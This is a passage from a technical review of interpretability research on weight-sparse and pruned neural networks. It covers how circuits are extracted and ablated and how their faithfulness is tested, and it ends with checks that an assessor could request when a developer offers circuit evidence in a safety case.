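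Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a short description of when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

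To test a rule, they compared the model's average error under different conditions. Suppose that removing a weight raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies brings the error down to 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply brings the error down to 2.09, the remaining text accounts for 10%. The score is the smaller of the share recovered and one minus the share that the remaining text accounts for:

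score = min(0.80, 1 − 0.10) = 0.80

A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens. The second condition excludes a rule such as "always", which would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

The researchers tested MLP weights from four models. Drori had trained two of them, one sparse and one dense, on simple stories using the same architecture. The other two were OpenAI's sparse Python model and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense language model. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules consistently scored well across ten further samples.

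| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for new text. The stricter test lowers all the figures but greatly widens the gap between sparse and dense models. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text.

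Dense models are at a disadvantage here because their work is spread over far more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. But the sparse models also did better when compared on weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had reliable rules.

One neuron in the Python model seemed to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had separate rules. For example, some mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. A label for the whole neuron would miss these differences.

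The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does then. Nearly all concern one token or its immediate neighbours, so a weight that depends on a longer passage, or on meaning, would probably count as unexplained. The choice of language model also changed the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most parameters in a sparse model now have an explanation, because a weight of zero does nothing and needs no rule. That is true, but it makes the result sound better than it is. If 99% of a model's weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest brings the total to more than 99%, but an assessor would still need explanations for the other 85% of the nonzero weights.

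### The cost of scattered zeros

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, get most of their speed from circuits called tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, these blocks consist mostly of zeros, so most of the multiplications are by zero.

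The chip also has more flexible units that can skip the zeros, but they are much slower. Gao and colleagues report that the H100, a widely used GPU, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on tensor cores and 60 trillion on everything else. The flexible units would therefore have to skip about 94% of the multiplications to match the tensor cores. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the flexible units were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

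Training is also inefficient because the algorithm has to calculate an adjustment for every weight before it can decide which to keep, so this step stays dense. Many neurons also stop being active during training, which wastes capacity. The researchers expect improvements in both areas, but they argue that even specially designed chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They therefore consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

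The researchers also had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their long-term aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Gao argues that understanding even a model of that size could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. Another option is to train a sparse model to explain only some of a dense model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The researchers suggest this could provide evidence for a safety case.

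In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the cost and the difficulty of scaling past tens of millions of weights as unsolved. Work since the original study has made progress on parts of the problem, but mostly with much less sparse models.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, applied the same rule of keeping the largest weights to models with about 416 million parameters. In their sparsest model, 90% of the weights were zero, leaving roughly 42 million nonzero. The model learned only to predict the next step in short, artificial logic proofs, so this result does not show that the method works for a general language model of that size.

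*AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) tests a way to train sparse networks with less computation. Its experiments use GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and 80% of the weights in the final network's attention and MLP matrices are zero. The existing AC/DC method alternates between sparse and fully dense phases, so the choice of which weights to keep can change during training. The new variant replaces the dense phases with ones that restore only a quarter of the removed weights, so about 40% of the weights are in use instead of all of them. The experiments measure language ability, not circuit size, and the final network still keeps one weight in five in these matrices, far more than one in 1,000.

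In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA (2026) present GPU software that efficiently handles irregular sparsity in MLP blocks. They report that a simple training penalty can produce over 99% sparsity in these blocks with little effect on performance, and that the savings in time and energy grow with model size. Their goal was efficiency, so it remains to be seen whether such models are easier to understand.

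Researchers can also avoid training from scratch by starting with a finished dense network, as in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

### A testbed with known units

Activation sparsity may take less compute to scale up. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories without limiting the number of nonzero weights. Each of its five MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but for each token, only the eight with the largest activations can contribute to the output.

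They trained 35 models with different widths and limits on activity, and found that the error on new text roughly followed

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per entry of the residual stream and K is the number that can be active. Wider models had lower error, and stricter limits raised it. According to the formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the error the same. This is encouraging, but the formula comes from very small models and may not hold for large ones.

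To measure how well people could understand the neurons, the researchers had a language model describe each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The predictions were 86.6% accurate for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same error on new text, and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. The last comparison shows that extra width does not account for most of the gain.

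The circuits were also small. The full model gave "eat" a 98% probability of being the next word after the start of a story in which a hungry character goes looking for something. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability when every other neuron was set to zero. Removing just those 11 cut the probability to about a fifth of its original value. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the same 95% threshold, and the median was 12. These sizes are not comparable with those reported by Gao and colleagues, whose circuits each cover a whole task rather than a single prediction.

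The model's main purpose is to test other interpretability methods. When a sparse autoencoder finds features in an ordinary network, nobody has a correct list to check them against. In this model, the output of an MLP block is the sum of contributions from eight known neurons, so researchers can check whether a method finds those neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct an MLP block's output from that output alone, with a transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict the output from the block's input. They measured how closely the features each method found matched the neurons' real output vectors, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. The transcoder remained ahead when the researchers changed how many features could be active, so its advantage did not depend on exactly matching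 the model's limit.

Explanations that come from a second network can mislead, because an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well with features that differ considerably from the units that produced them. The transcoder's features matched those units better, but still far from perfectly, even in a model that suited both methods.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks, which has eight times as many neurons. Most of the signal from each sparse neuron went to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined signals from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to body parts, expressions of time and other unrelated patterns.

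The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixing. Earlier tests mostly used artificial concepts that researchers had defined, while the concepts here came from training on real text. But the dense block learned only to imitate a block that was already sparse, so the experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons but leaves open whether ordinary training produces them in the same way.

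## Extracting a circuit and checking that the network really uses it

Sparse training leaves a network with few connections, but someone still has to find the ones that produce a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues automated this search by training a set of on-off switches. Their method finds small circuits, but later experiments showed that a small, readable circuit can do a task differently from the full network.

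### A switch for every node

Gao and colleagues train switches much like the masks of Csordás and colleagues, but for nodes instead of individual weights. When a switch is off, a fixed value replaces the node's activation on every token of every example. Training changes only the switches, to minimise

task error + λ × (number of nodes kept)

The number λ is the penalty for each node kept. The researchers started tuning from λ = 0.0001, at which a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task error by more than 0.0001.

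Training normally makes small adjustments, but a switch with only two positions cannot be adjusted slightly. The researchers therefore give each node a value between −1 and 1 and turn its switch on when the value is positive. To decide whether to raise or lower the value, the training algorithm treats the switch as if it changed smoothly. Afterwards, the researchers look for how many nodes are needed to reach the target error.

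The search runs 256 times for each model and task, with different settings, and the results improve greatly over the runs. The final circuits are much smaller than those from a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect on the error. But a search this thorough is also more likely to find circuits that score well for the wrong reason.

### What replaces a missing node

Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, averaging each node's activation over the general training text. Besides mean and zero ablation, researchers use resample ablation, which replaces a node's activation with the one it had on another input.

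*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that whether neurons seem to hold knowledge can depend on what replaces their activations. A small language model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their activations from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so zeroing had mainly removed a steady signal, not knowledge about any particular city.

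Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice of ablation can also change which circuit counts as correct. Their example is a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Its weights come from a human-written program, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One connection supplies only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs that connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, which leaves the positions unchanged. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task".

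### Sufficient and necessary

A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when everything outside it is ablated, and necessary if the network fails at the task when only the circuit is ablated. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) adds a third requirement, that the circuit contain no redundant connections. The circuits that Gao and colleagues extracted passed the tests for sufficiency and necessity under mean ablation.

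Scores for sufficiency can be surprisingly fragile. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers scored it by

100% × (circuit's preference for "Mary" over "John") / (full model's preference)

and got 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated individual connections instead of whole components, used resample instead of mean ablation, or ablated at every token instead of only the tokens that the circuit specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

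Scores also varied widely between sentences, which the averages didn't show. Even with the method fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits differed most from the full model. This circuit and one for completing programmers' documentation failed to match the model even on ordinary examples of their tasks. The researchers concluded that safety-critical applications need more robust circuits.

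The necessity test has a different weakness, because removing important nodes may damage many tasks at once. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but much less consistent within a task. A useful necessity test therefore also removes another task's circuit and compares the damage.

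Both tests compare only outputs, so neither shows that the circuit works in the same way as the full network.

### Circuits that the network does not use

Drori looked for this problem in a February 2026 replication of the sparse-model work, using three tasks and models trained on simple stories. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

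The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, but on the punctuation task only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation for the same error, so Drori used it for the remaining experiments.

Drori then replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense one, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A network trained on ordinary stories should not contain a mechanism for this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed only about ten nodes for a similar error, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough that a researcher could mistake it for a real mechanism.

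Another circuit left out a crucial step in how the network chooses a pronoun. In the full network, an attention head finds the name in the sentence and copies information about it to the last token. The pruned circuit had no nodes for finding the name, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes were strongly active only on names, so an average over all the tokens mostly reflected the name.

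Nodes could also represent different things in the pruned and full networks. One node activated negatively on female names in the circuit but positively on male names in the full network. Another node identified questions in the pruned network, but in the full network its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question.

The clearest evidence came from the task with two names. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right continuation is "him", to match the first name. All the examples used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so two rules gave the right answer:

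- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name

The rules disagree when both people are men or both are women. The full network scored 81% on such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times, varying the random starting point and the order of examples, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of those 77 circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. Runs that differed only in their random choices could therefore produce circuits that behaved in opposite ways on new sentences.

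The models were small and the tasks simple, and zero ablation probably made the circuits less faithful. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. The results therefore don't show that the circuits published by Gao and colleagues are wrong. Their bracket-counting circuit has better support than most, because it correctly predicted new errors in the full network.

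Drori also limits the criticism to the pruning method. Sparse training may still make networks easier to understand, but researchers need to repeat the comparison of circuit sizes with a more faithful extraction method.

Favoring small explanations can cause similar problems in other tools. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a method that traces circuits through a second trained network. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the method replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs, a substitution that common sparsity penalties encouraged.

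### How LayerNorm makes up for missing nodes

Such small circuits can work partly because LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its overall spread. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 to the part of the stream that favours "he". The total is 10, and if the spread is 20, LayerNorm reduces it to 0.5. A pruned circuit keeps ten of these nodes, which add only 1. But removing all the other nodes also reduces the spread. If it falls to 2, LayerNorm again gives 0.5, so the ten nodes appear to produce the full effect of the 100.

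Drori closed this loophole by recording each divisor in the full network and using the same one in the pruned network. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same error. On sentences where both people had the same gender, the circuits did better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. Drori still thinks freezing the divisor is right in principle, though it does not solve the whole problem.

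Gao and colleagues use a variant called RMSNorm, which also rescales the stream, so the same loophole could affect their circuits.

Zhang measured the effect in vision transformers. When circuits trained without any safeguard had to use the full network's divisors, they lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy in the dense network but only 11.3 points in a network with 90% of its weights pruned. The loophole can therefore inflate circuit accuracy more in one network than in another and distort a comparison between them. It may not cancel out in results such as the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense language models.

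### Stricter ways to extract a circuit

Zhang built three controls into an evaluation called IMPACT, which learns circuits for individual image classes with similar switches.

The first control trains each circuit to match the network's own decisions instead of the correct labels. Training on the labels rewards a circuit for correcting the network's mistakes. In the network with 90% of its weights pruned, label-trained circuits separated their class from the rest with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the network. Zhang also searched for circuits that would assign images of an unrelated class to the target class. These circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19% of the dense network's nodes, much like Drori's nonsense circuit. With randomly assigned labels, accuracy was close to chance.

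Matching the network's decisions removes the incentive to find rules like these, but it can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on all the examples. In Drori's sentences about a man and a woman, a circuit using the wrong rule would match the network's correct decisions just as well.

The second control limits LayerNorm. At each one, the circuit divides by

max(s_full, s)

where s is the spread in the pruned network and s_full is the spread in the full network on the same image. The circuit can therefore never amplify its activations more than the full network would. Zhang first tried using s_full alone, as Drori had, but training became unstable and nine circuits ended up with no nodes at all. The limit also means that a circuit cannot run by itself, since it needs the full network to supply s_full.

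The third control compares circuits only when they reproduce their networks equally well. Otherwise, a circuit might be smaller just because it is less accurate. Zhang measures the match with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e)/(1 − e)

where p is the share of images on which the circuit and the network agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a network identifies an alligator in ten of 100 images. A useless circuit that never identifies one agrees with the network on 90 images. Chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. For each class, Zhang trims every circuit to the lowest κ that any of the compared networks' circuits reached, which averaged 0.69.

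The controls make the results more trustworthy but the circuits much harder to read. On average, a circuit for one class contained about 11,000 of the dense network's 74,160 nodes (15%). Before trimming, the circuits' predictions still differed from their networks' predictions on about one test image in ten.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test with two conditions. If a researcher claims that two activations of a node mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect the result. If a node is supposed to be irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it normally takes, not just its average, should not affect the result either. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Only some tasks satisfy the first condition, and in early experiments the second was much harder to meet than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation.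 In its full form it treats every path through the network separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Drori thinks the test may be too strict.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation partly by arguing that unusual combinations of activations should harm performance much more often than they help it. This is probably true when nodes are removed at random, but a trained mask can select the rare combinations that help.

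In response to Drori's results, Bushnaq, who works on splitting a network's weights into simpler components, described how the search for a circuit can discard nodes that have large effects. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score for "he" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can discard them. Bushnaq's remedy is to ablate only some of the discarded nodes at a time, chosen either at random or by a second algorithm, the adversary, which searches for the choice that does the most damage. Removing only one of the two nodes changes the score by 5, which shows that they matter.

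Bushnaq's team makes the adversary choose its nodes once for a whole batch, because if it could choose different nodes for every example, it might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The team already trains its own decompositions this way. Bushnaq expects the method would also make freezing LayerNorm unnecessary. Researchers don't yet know how large the circuits in sparse language models would be under this test.

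### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score may not identify a single circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits did the task perfectly. Each could be read as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average.

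Larger networks had more possible explanations. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They extracted one circuit for the task with John and Mary, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about as many as expected by chance. Each circuit got every example right on its own, which passed the test for sufficiency. Removing either one left the network about 46% accurate, no better than guessing between the two names, so each also passed the test for necessity.

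Chen and colleagues conclude that the network has many mechanisms for the same task. Some redundancy is plausible, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B produce an answer at the same time. But Chen and colleagues used trained masks with zero ablation, the same combination that gave Drori a circuit for a nonsense task. Two different circuits could mean that the network does the task in two ways, or that the search built at least one of them from parts that normally do something else.

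Yavuz tested redundancy without training a mask. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations from the simpler question about Simba, which usually shifted the model's preference from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

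Overlap between circuits is a poor test of whether they are right. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) compared two extraction methods whose circuits both shared many nodes with a reference circuit, but one method's circuits were more faithful than the other's. Repeating an extraction can also produce a circuit with different nodes. When Zhang extracted circuits twice with the images in the same order, the two versions were similar in size, but only about 65% of the nodes that appeared in either version appeared in both.

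Whether a circuit needs to be unique depends on what people want from it. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it reliably predicts what the network will do or shows how to change it. That could be enough for a tester looking for new failures, but not for an assessor who wants to show that the network has no other way of reaching a decision.

### What an assessor should ask for

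Suppose a developer presents a circuit that appears to find a runway by its painted edges. If every image used for extraction also shows lights along those edges, a different circuit might use the lights and score just as well. The assessor should ask for images where the two cues disagree, such as a runway with worn paint and working lights, and test both the circuit and the full network on them. The same check exposed the wrong pronoun rule. It works only if someone thinks of the alternative rule, so extracting a circuit doesn't entirely remove the need for testers to imagine alternatives.

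The developer should also run the same search on a nonsense task, such as reporting a runway whenever the image shows a hangar. If the resulting circuit is nearly as small and accurate as the real one, the real circuit's size is weak evidence that the network uses it. Repeating the real search from different random starts would show whether it finds the same rule each time. The assessor needs to see every run that reached the target, since a developer who shows only the neatest circuit may be leaving out others that contradict it.

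A simpler check is to compare each node's activations in the circuit with its activations in the full network on the same images. This would have revealed the nodes that changed meaning in Drori's experiments. The developer should also choose the ablation method and the measure of success before extracting the circuit, and report results for the images on which the circuit does worst as well as the average.

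The most persuasive evidence would be a correct prediction about the full network, especially one that nobody would have made without the circuit. Even then, the safety case should claim only that the circuit accounts for a stated share of decisions on a stated range of images, because other parts of the network may determine the decisions outside that range.

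## Pruning or decomposing a network that is already trained

Most networks that need explaining are dense and already trained, and training sparse replacements would be very expensive. Pruning the existing networks costs much less, and engineers often do it anyway to save memory and energy. If pruning also made networks easier to understand, manufacturers could gain transparency at almost no extra cost.

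### Single units in pruned image classifiers

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this idea on the image classifier ResNet-50. They repeatedly removed 20% of its remaining weights and retrained it, until few weights were left. At each stage they examined 2,048 units in the final layers. A unit counted as interpretable if the part of an image where it was most active overlapped a region that people had labelled, such as a colour, a texture or an object. This was a low bar, since the overlap had to be only 5% of the two regions' combined area.

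The number of interpretable units hardly changed until fewer than about 17% of the weights remained, and then it fell along with accuracy, so pruning did not make the network more interpretable. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network still were, and about 70% of those still detected the same thing.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) used a different measure in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* and found almost no correlation (0.092) between how heavily they pruned the classifier GoogLeNet and how interpretable its units were. Their score is high when the images that strongly activate a unit look alike, which makes it easy to guess what else will activate it. Networks that were right only 0.1% of the time could also score well, so a high score is little evidence that anyone could understand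 a correct decision.

Neither study looked at circuits. Even if pruning leaves each unit much as it was, a decision might depend on fewer of them.

### Pruning a vision transformer

Zhang tested that possibility with IMPACT. The main network was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.5 with a typical input of about 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with a typical input of about 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda removes the larger weight first.

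Pruning lowers accuracy, so Zhang trained the pruned networks a little more while holding the removed weights at zero. Because this fine-tuning changes even an unpruned network, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same fine-tuning as a control.

Fine-tuning made single neurons worse at separating classes, and pruning reversed a little of that loss. One score measured how well a neuron's activation separates a class from the others, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It averaged 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in the control, which was fine-tuned but not pruned, and 0.791 in the network with 70% of its weights pruned. Without the control, pruning would have appeared to cause the loss.

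Zhang measured how far a network's normalised cut fell below the average for its shuffled copies. A larger gap means more modular weights. Zhang also extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes and compared the circuits at equal fidelity to the networks they came from.

| Network | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Circuit's share of remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
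| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned without pruning | 81.6% | 0.27 | – | – |
| 70% pruned, fine-tuned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% pruned, fine-tuned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Pruning made the weights much more modular, mainly because of which weights it removed. The gap between the 70%-pruned network and its shuffled copies was 0.54, but it fell to 0.33 when the copies kept the same positions empty.

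Across two levels of pruning and two ways of fine-tuning, the circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger than in the original network, or about 420 to 620 extra nodes per class. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning added another 0.58. A simpler pruning method, which removes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs, added 2.12 points in total.

Pruning also did not make the circuits more separate. In the original network, 2.66% of all nodes appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits. Relative to the circuits, this shared core was slightly larger in the 70%-pruned networks and about 11% larger in the 90%-pruned ones.

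Some of the growth may come from the extraction method, because pruned networks are more fragile. When Zhang set a random tenth of the nodes to their average values, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned networks kept about half, and the 90%-pruned ones kept almost none. The pruned networks' circuits might therefore need extra nodes to withstand mean ablation. When Zhang used resample ablation instead, the 70%-pruned network still had larger circuits than the original, but the 90%-pruned network no longer clearly did. None of the alternative settings showed a clear decrease in circuit size.

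### Why counting weights gives the opposite impression

The pruned circuits look far simpler when measured by their number of weights, although they take up a slightly larger share of the remaining network. Suppose the original network has 1,000 weights. An average class circuit contains 22.8% of them, or 228. Pruning 70% of the network's weights leaves 300, and the circuit contains 24.2% of those, or about 73, a drop of about two-thirds. Pruning 90% leaves 100, and the circuit contains about 25, a drop of nearly nine-tenths from the original.

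Zhang counts nodes because they are what a person has to interpret. Having fewer connections has some value, but a circuit for one class still has about 11,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read the diagram.

### Putting the removed weights back

The extracted circuits might have failed to shrink because they had little to do with how the network recognises a class. To check this, Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without fine-tuning, then restored some of them and measured, for each class, how much of the drop in the correct class's log-probability this reversed.

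Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the total damage from Wanda. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, undid at most 42%. A stricter comparison used weights outside the circuit that also matched the circuit's weights in layer and pruning score. Restoring the circuit's weights then undid 94% of the damage, while restoring the matched weights undid only 8%.

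Probability dropped most for American alligators. Pruning cut the network's accuracy on them from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. The circuits therefore identify connections that each class depends on, which makes it more informative that they did not shrink.

As the alligator example also illustrates, average accuracy can hide severe damage to one class, which is a risk for a manufacturer who prunes a network to fit a smaller computer. In the networks pruned to 90% and then fine-tuned, classes with larger circuits in the original network tended to lose more accuracy. The correlation was only about 0.4, so the manufacturer could use circuit size to choose which classes to test first, but not to decide which ones are safe.

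### Rewriting a matrix as two sparse ones

Pruning keeps the network's original units and removes some of their connections. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* describes a way to create new units instead. It takes a dense weight matrix W from a finished model and looks for two sparse matrices, A and B, whose product is close to it:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a new unit. The unit takes input from a few entries on one side and adds output to a few on the other. An algorithm adjusts A and B in turn to minimise the average of

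‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is an activation vector from sample text, while keeping the number of nonzero weights in A and B below a fixed limit. Sample text directs the accuracy to activations that the model actually produces. A version that uses no text at all reproduces the weights themselves more closely but predicts text less well when the factors are very sparse.

The researchers first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2. They got a close match using a few thousand tokens of text, while rival methods that train a replacement needed roughly a million. They then extracted circuits for four tasks, including the one with John and Mary. These circuits reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer connections than circuits from a transcoder, and removing fewer connections was enough to disrupt it. The result also held for a matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

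The circuits needed fewer connections because the factors were sparse. Splitting the matrix exactly into dense factors also creates new units, but circuits made from those units needed more connections.

In a harder test, the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2. The small errors added up, so they fine-tuned the nonzero weights. The final loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Conversion used about 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training the sparse model from the start used 2.9 billion. Circuit sizes were broadly similar on two tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit impaired the converted model's performance but hardly affected that of the model trained to be sparse.

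Conversion gave these favorable results in two models that each kept about a third of their weights. It has not matched the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues, which kept one weight in 1,000.

The units can also have many connections. In the main single-matrix comparison, A and B together had about 1.2 million nonzero weights, half as many as the original matrix. If A and B formed 768 units, roughly the number per layer in another of the GPT-2 experiments, each unit would have about 1,500 connections. A circuit made from such units could be far too large to read even if it were much smaller than competing circuits.

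The researchers inspected six prominent units in a number-comparison task, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit has one meaning or works independently of the others.

### Retraining attention to use fewer links

A finished model can also learn to do the same work with fewer connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put an on-off gate on every link between two tokens in every attention head. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the tokens' query and key, and a closed gate passes nothing. Further training then minimises

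expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is close to the original model's loss. The algorithm pushes harder for closed gates while the loss is below τ and eases off when it rises above.

Only 0.22% of the possible links stayed open in GPT-2, and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. For the 64-token passages used with GPT-2, that is fewer than ten links per attention head. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B.

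After the training, task circuits had up to 100 times fewer connections between components and up to four times fewer attention heads. These are the best cases, and for each model Draye and colleagues reported whichever ablation method, zero or mean, gave the smaller circuits. The training leaves the MLP blocks dense, so it may clarify where information moves but not what the model does with it.

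### Retraining a model around one behaviour

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains a model to concentrate one chosen behaviour in as few connections as possible. The method needs pairs of similar prompts with different right answers. The nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. When a connection is off, it carries the signal from the other prompt in the pair. The original weights stay frozen, and a small set of added weights, called an adapter, does the learning. Each round has four steps:

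1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Switch off the weakest 30%.
3. Train the adapter until the reduced circuit gives nearly the same output probabilities as the original model.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than five percentage points and a measure of error on other text, called perplexity, has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

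As in IMPACT, the training target is the original model's output rather than the correct answer. Otherwise, the adapter could learn a new way to do the task through the remaining connections.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit was smaller than one from the strongest existing method, which does not change the weights. The average reduction across all runs was about eightfold. The same search produced circuits 7.4 times larger on average when the adapter was not allowed to learn, so most of the gain comes from changing the model rather than from a better search.

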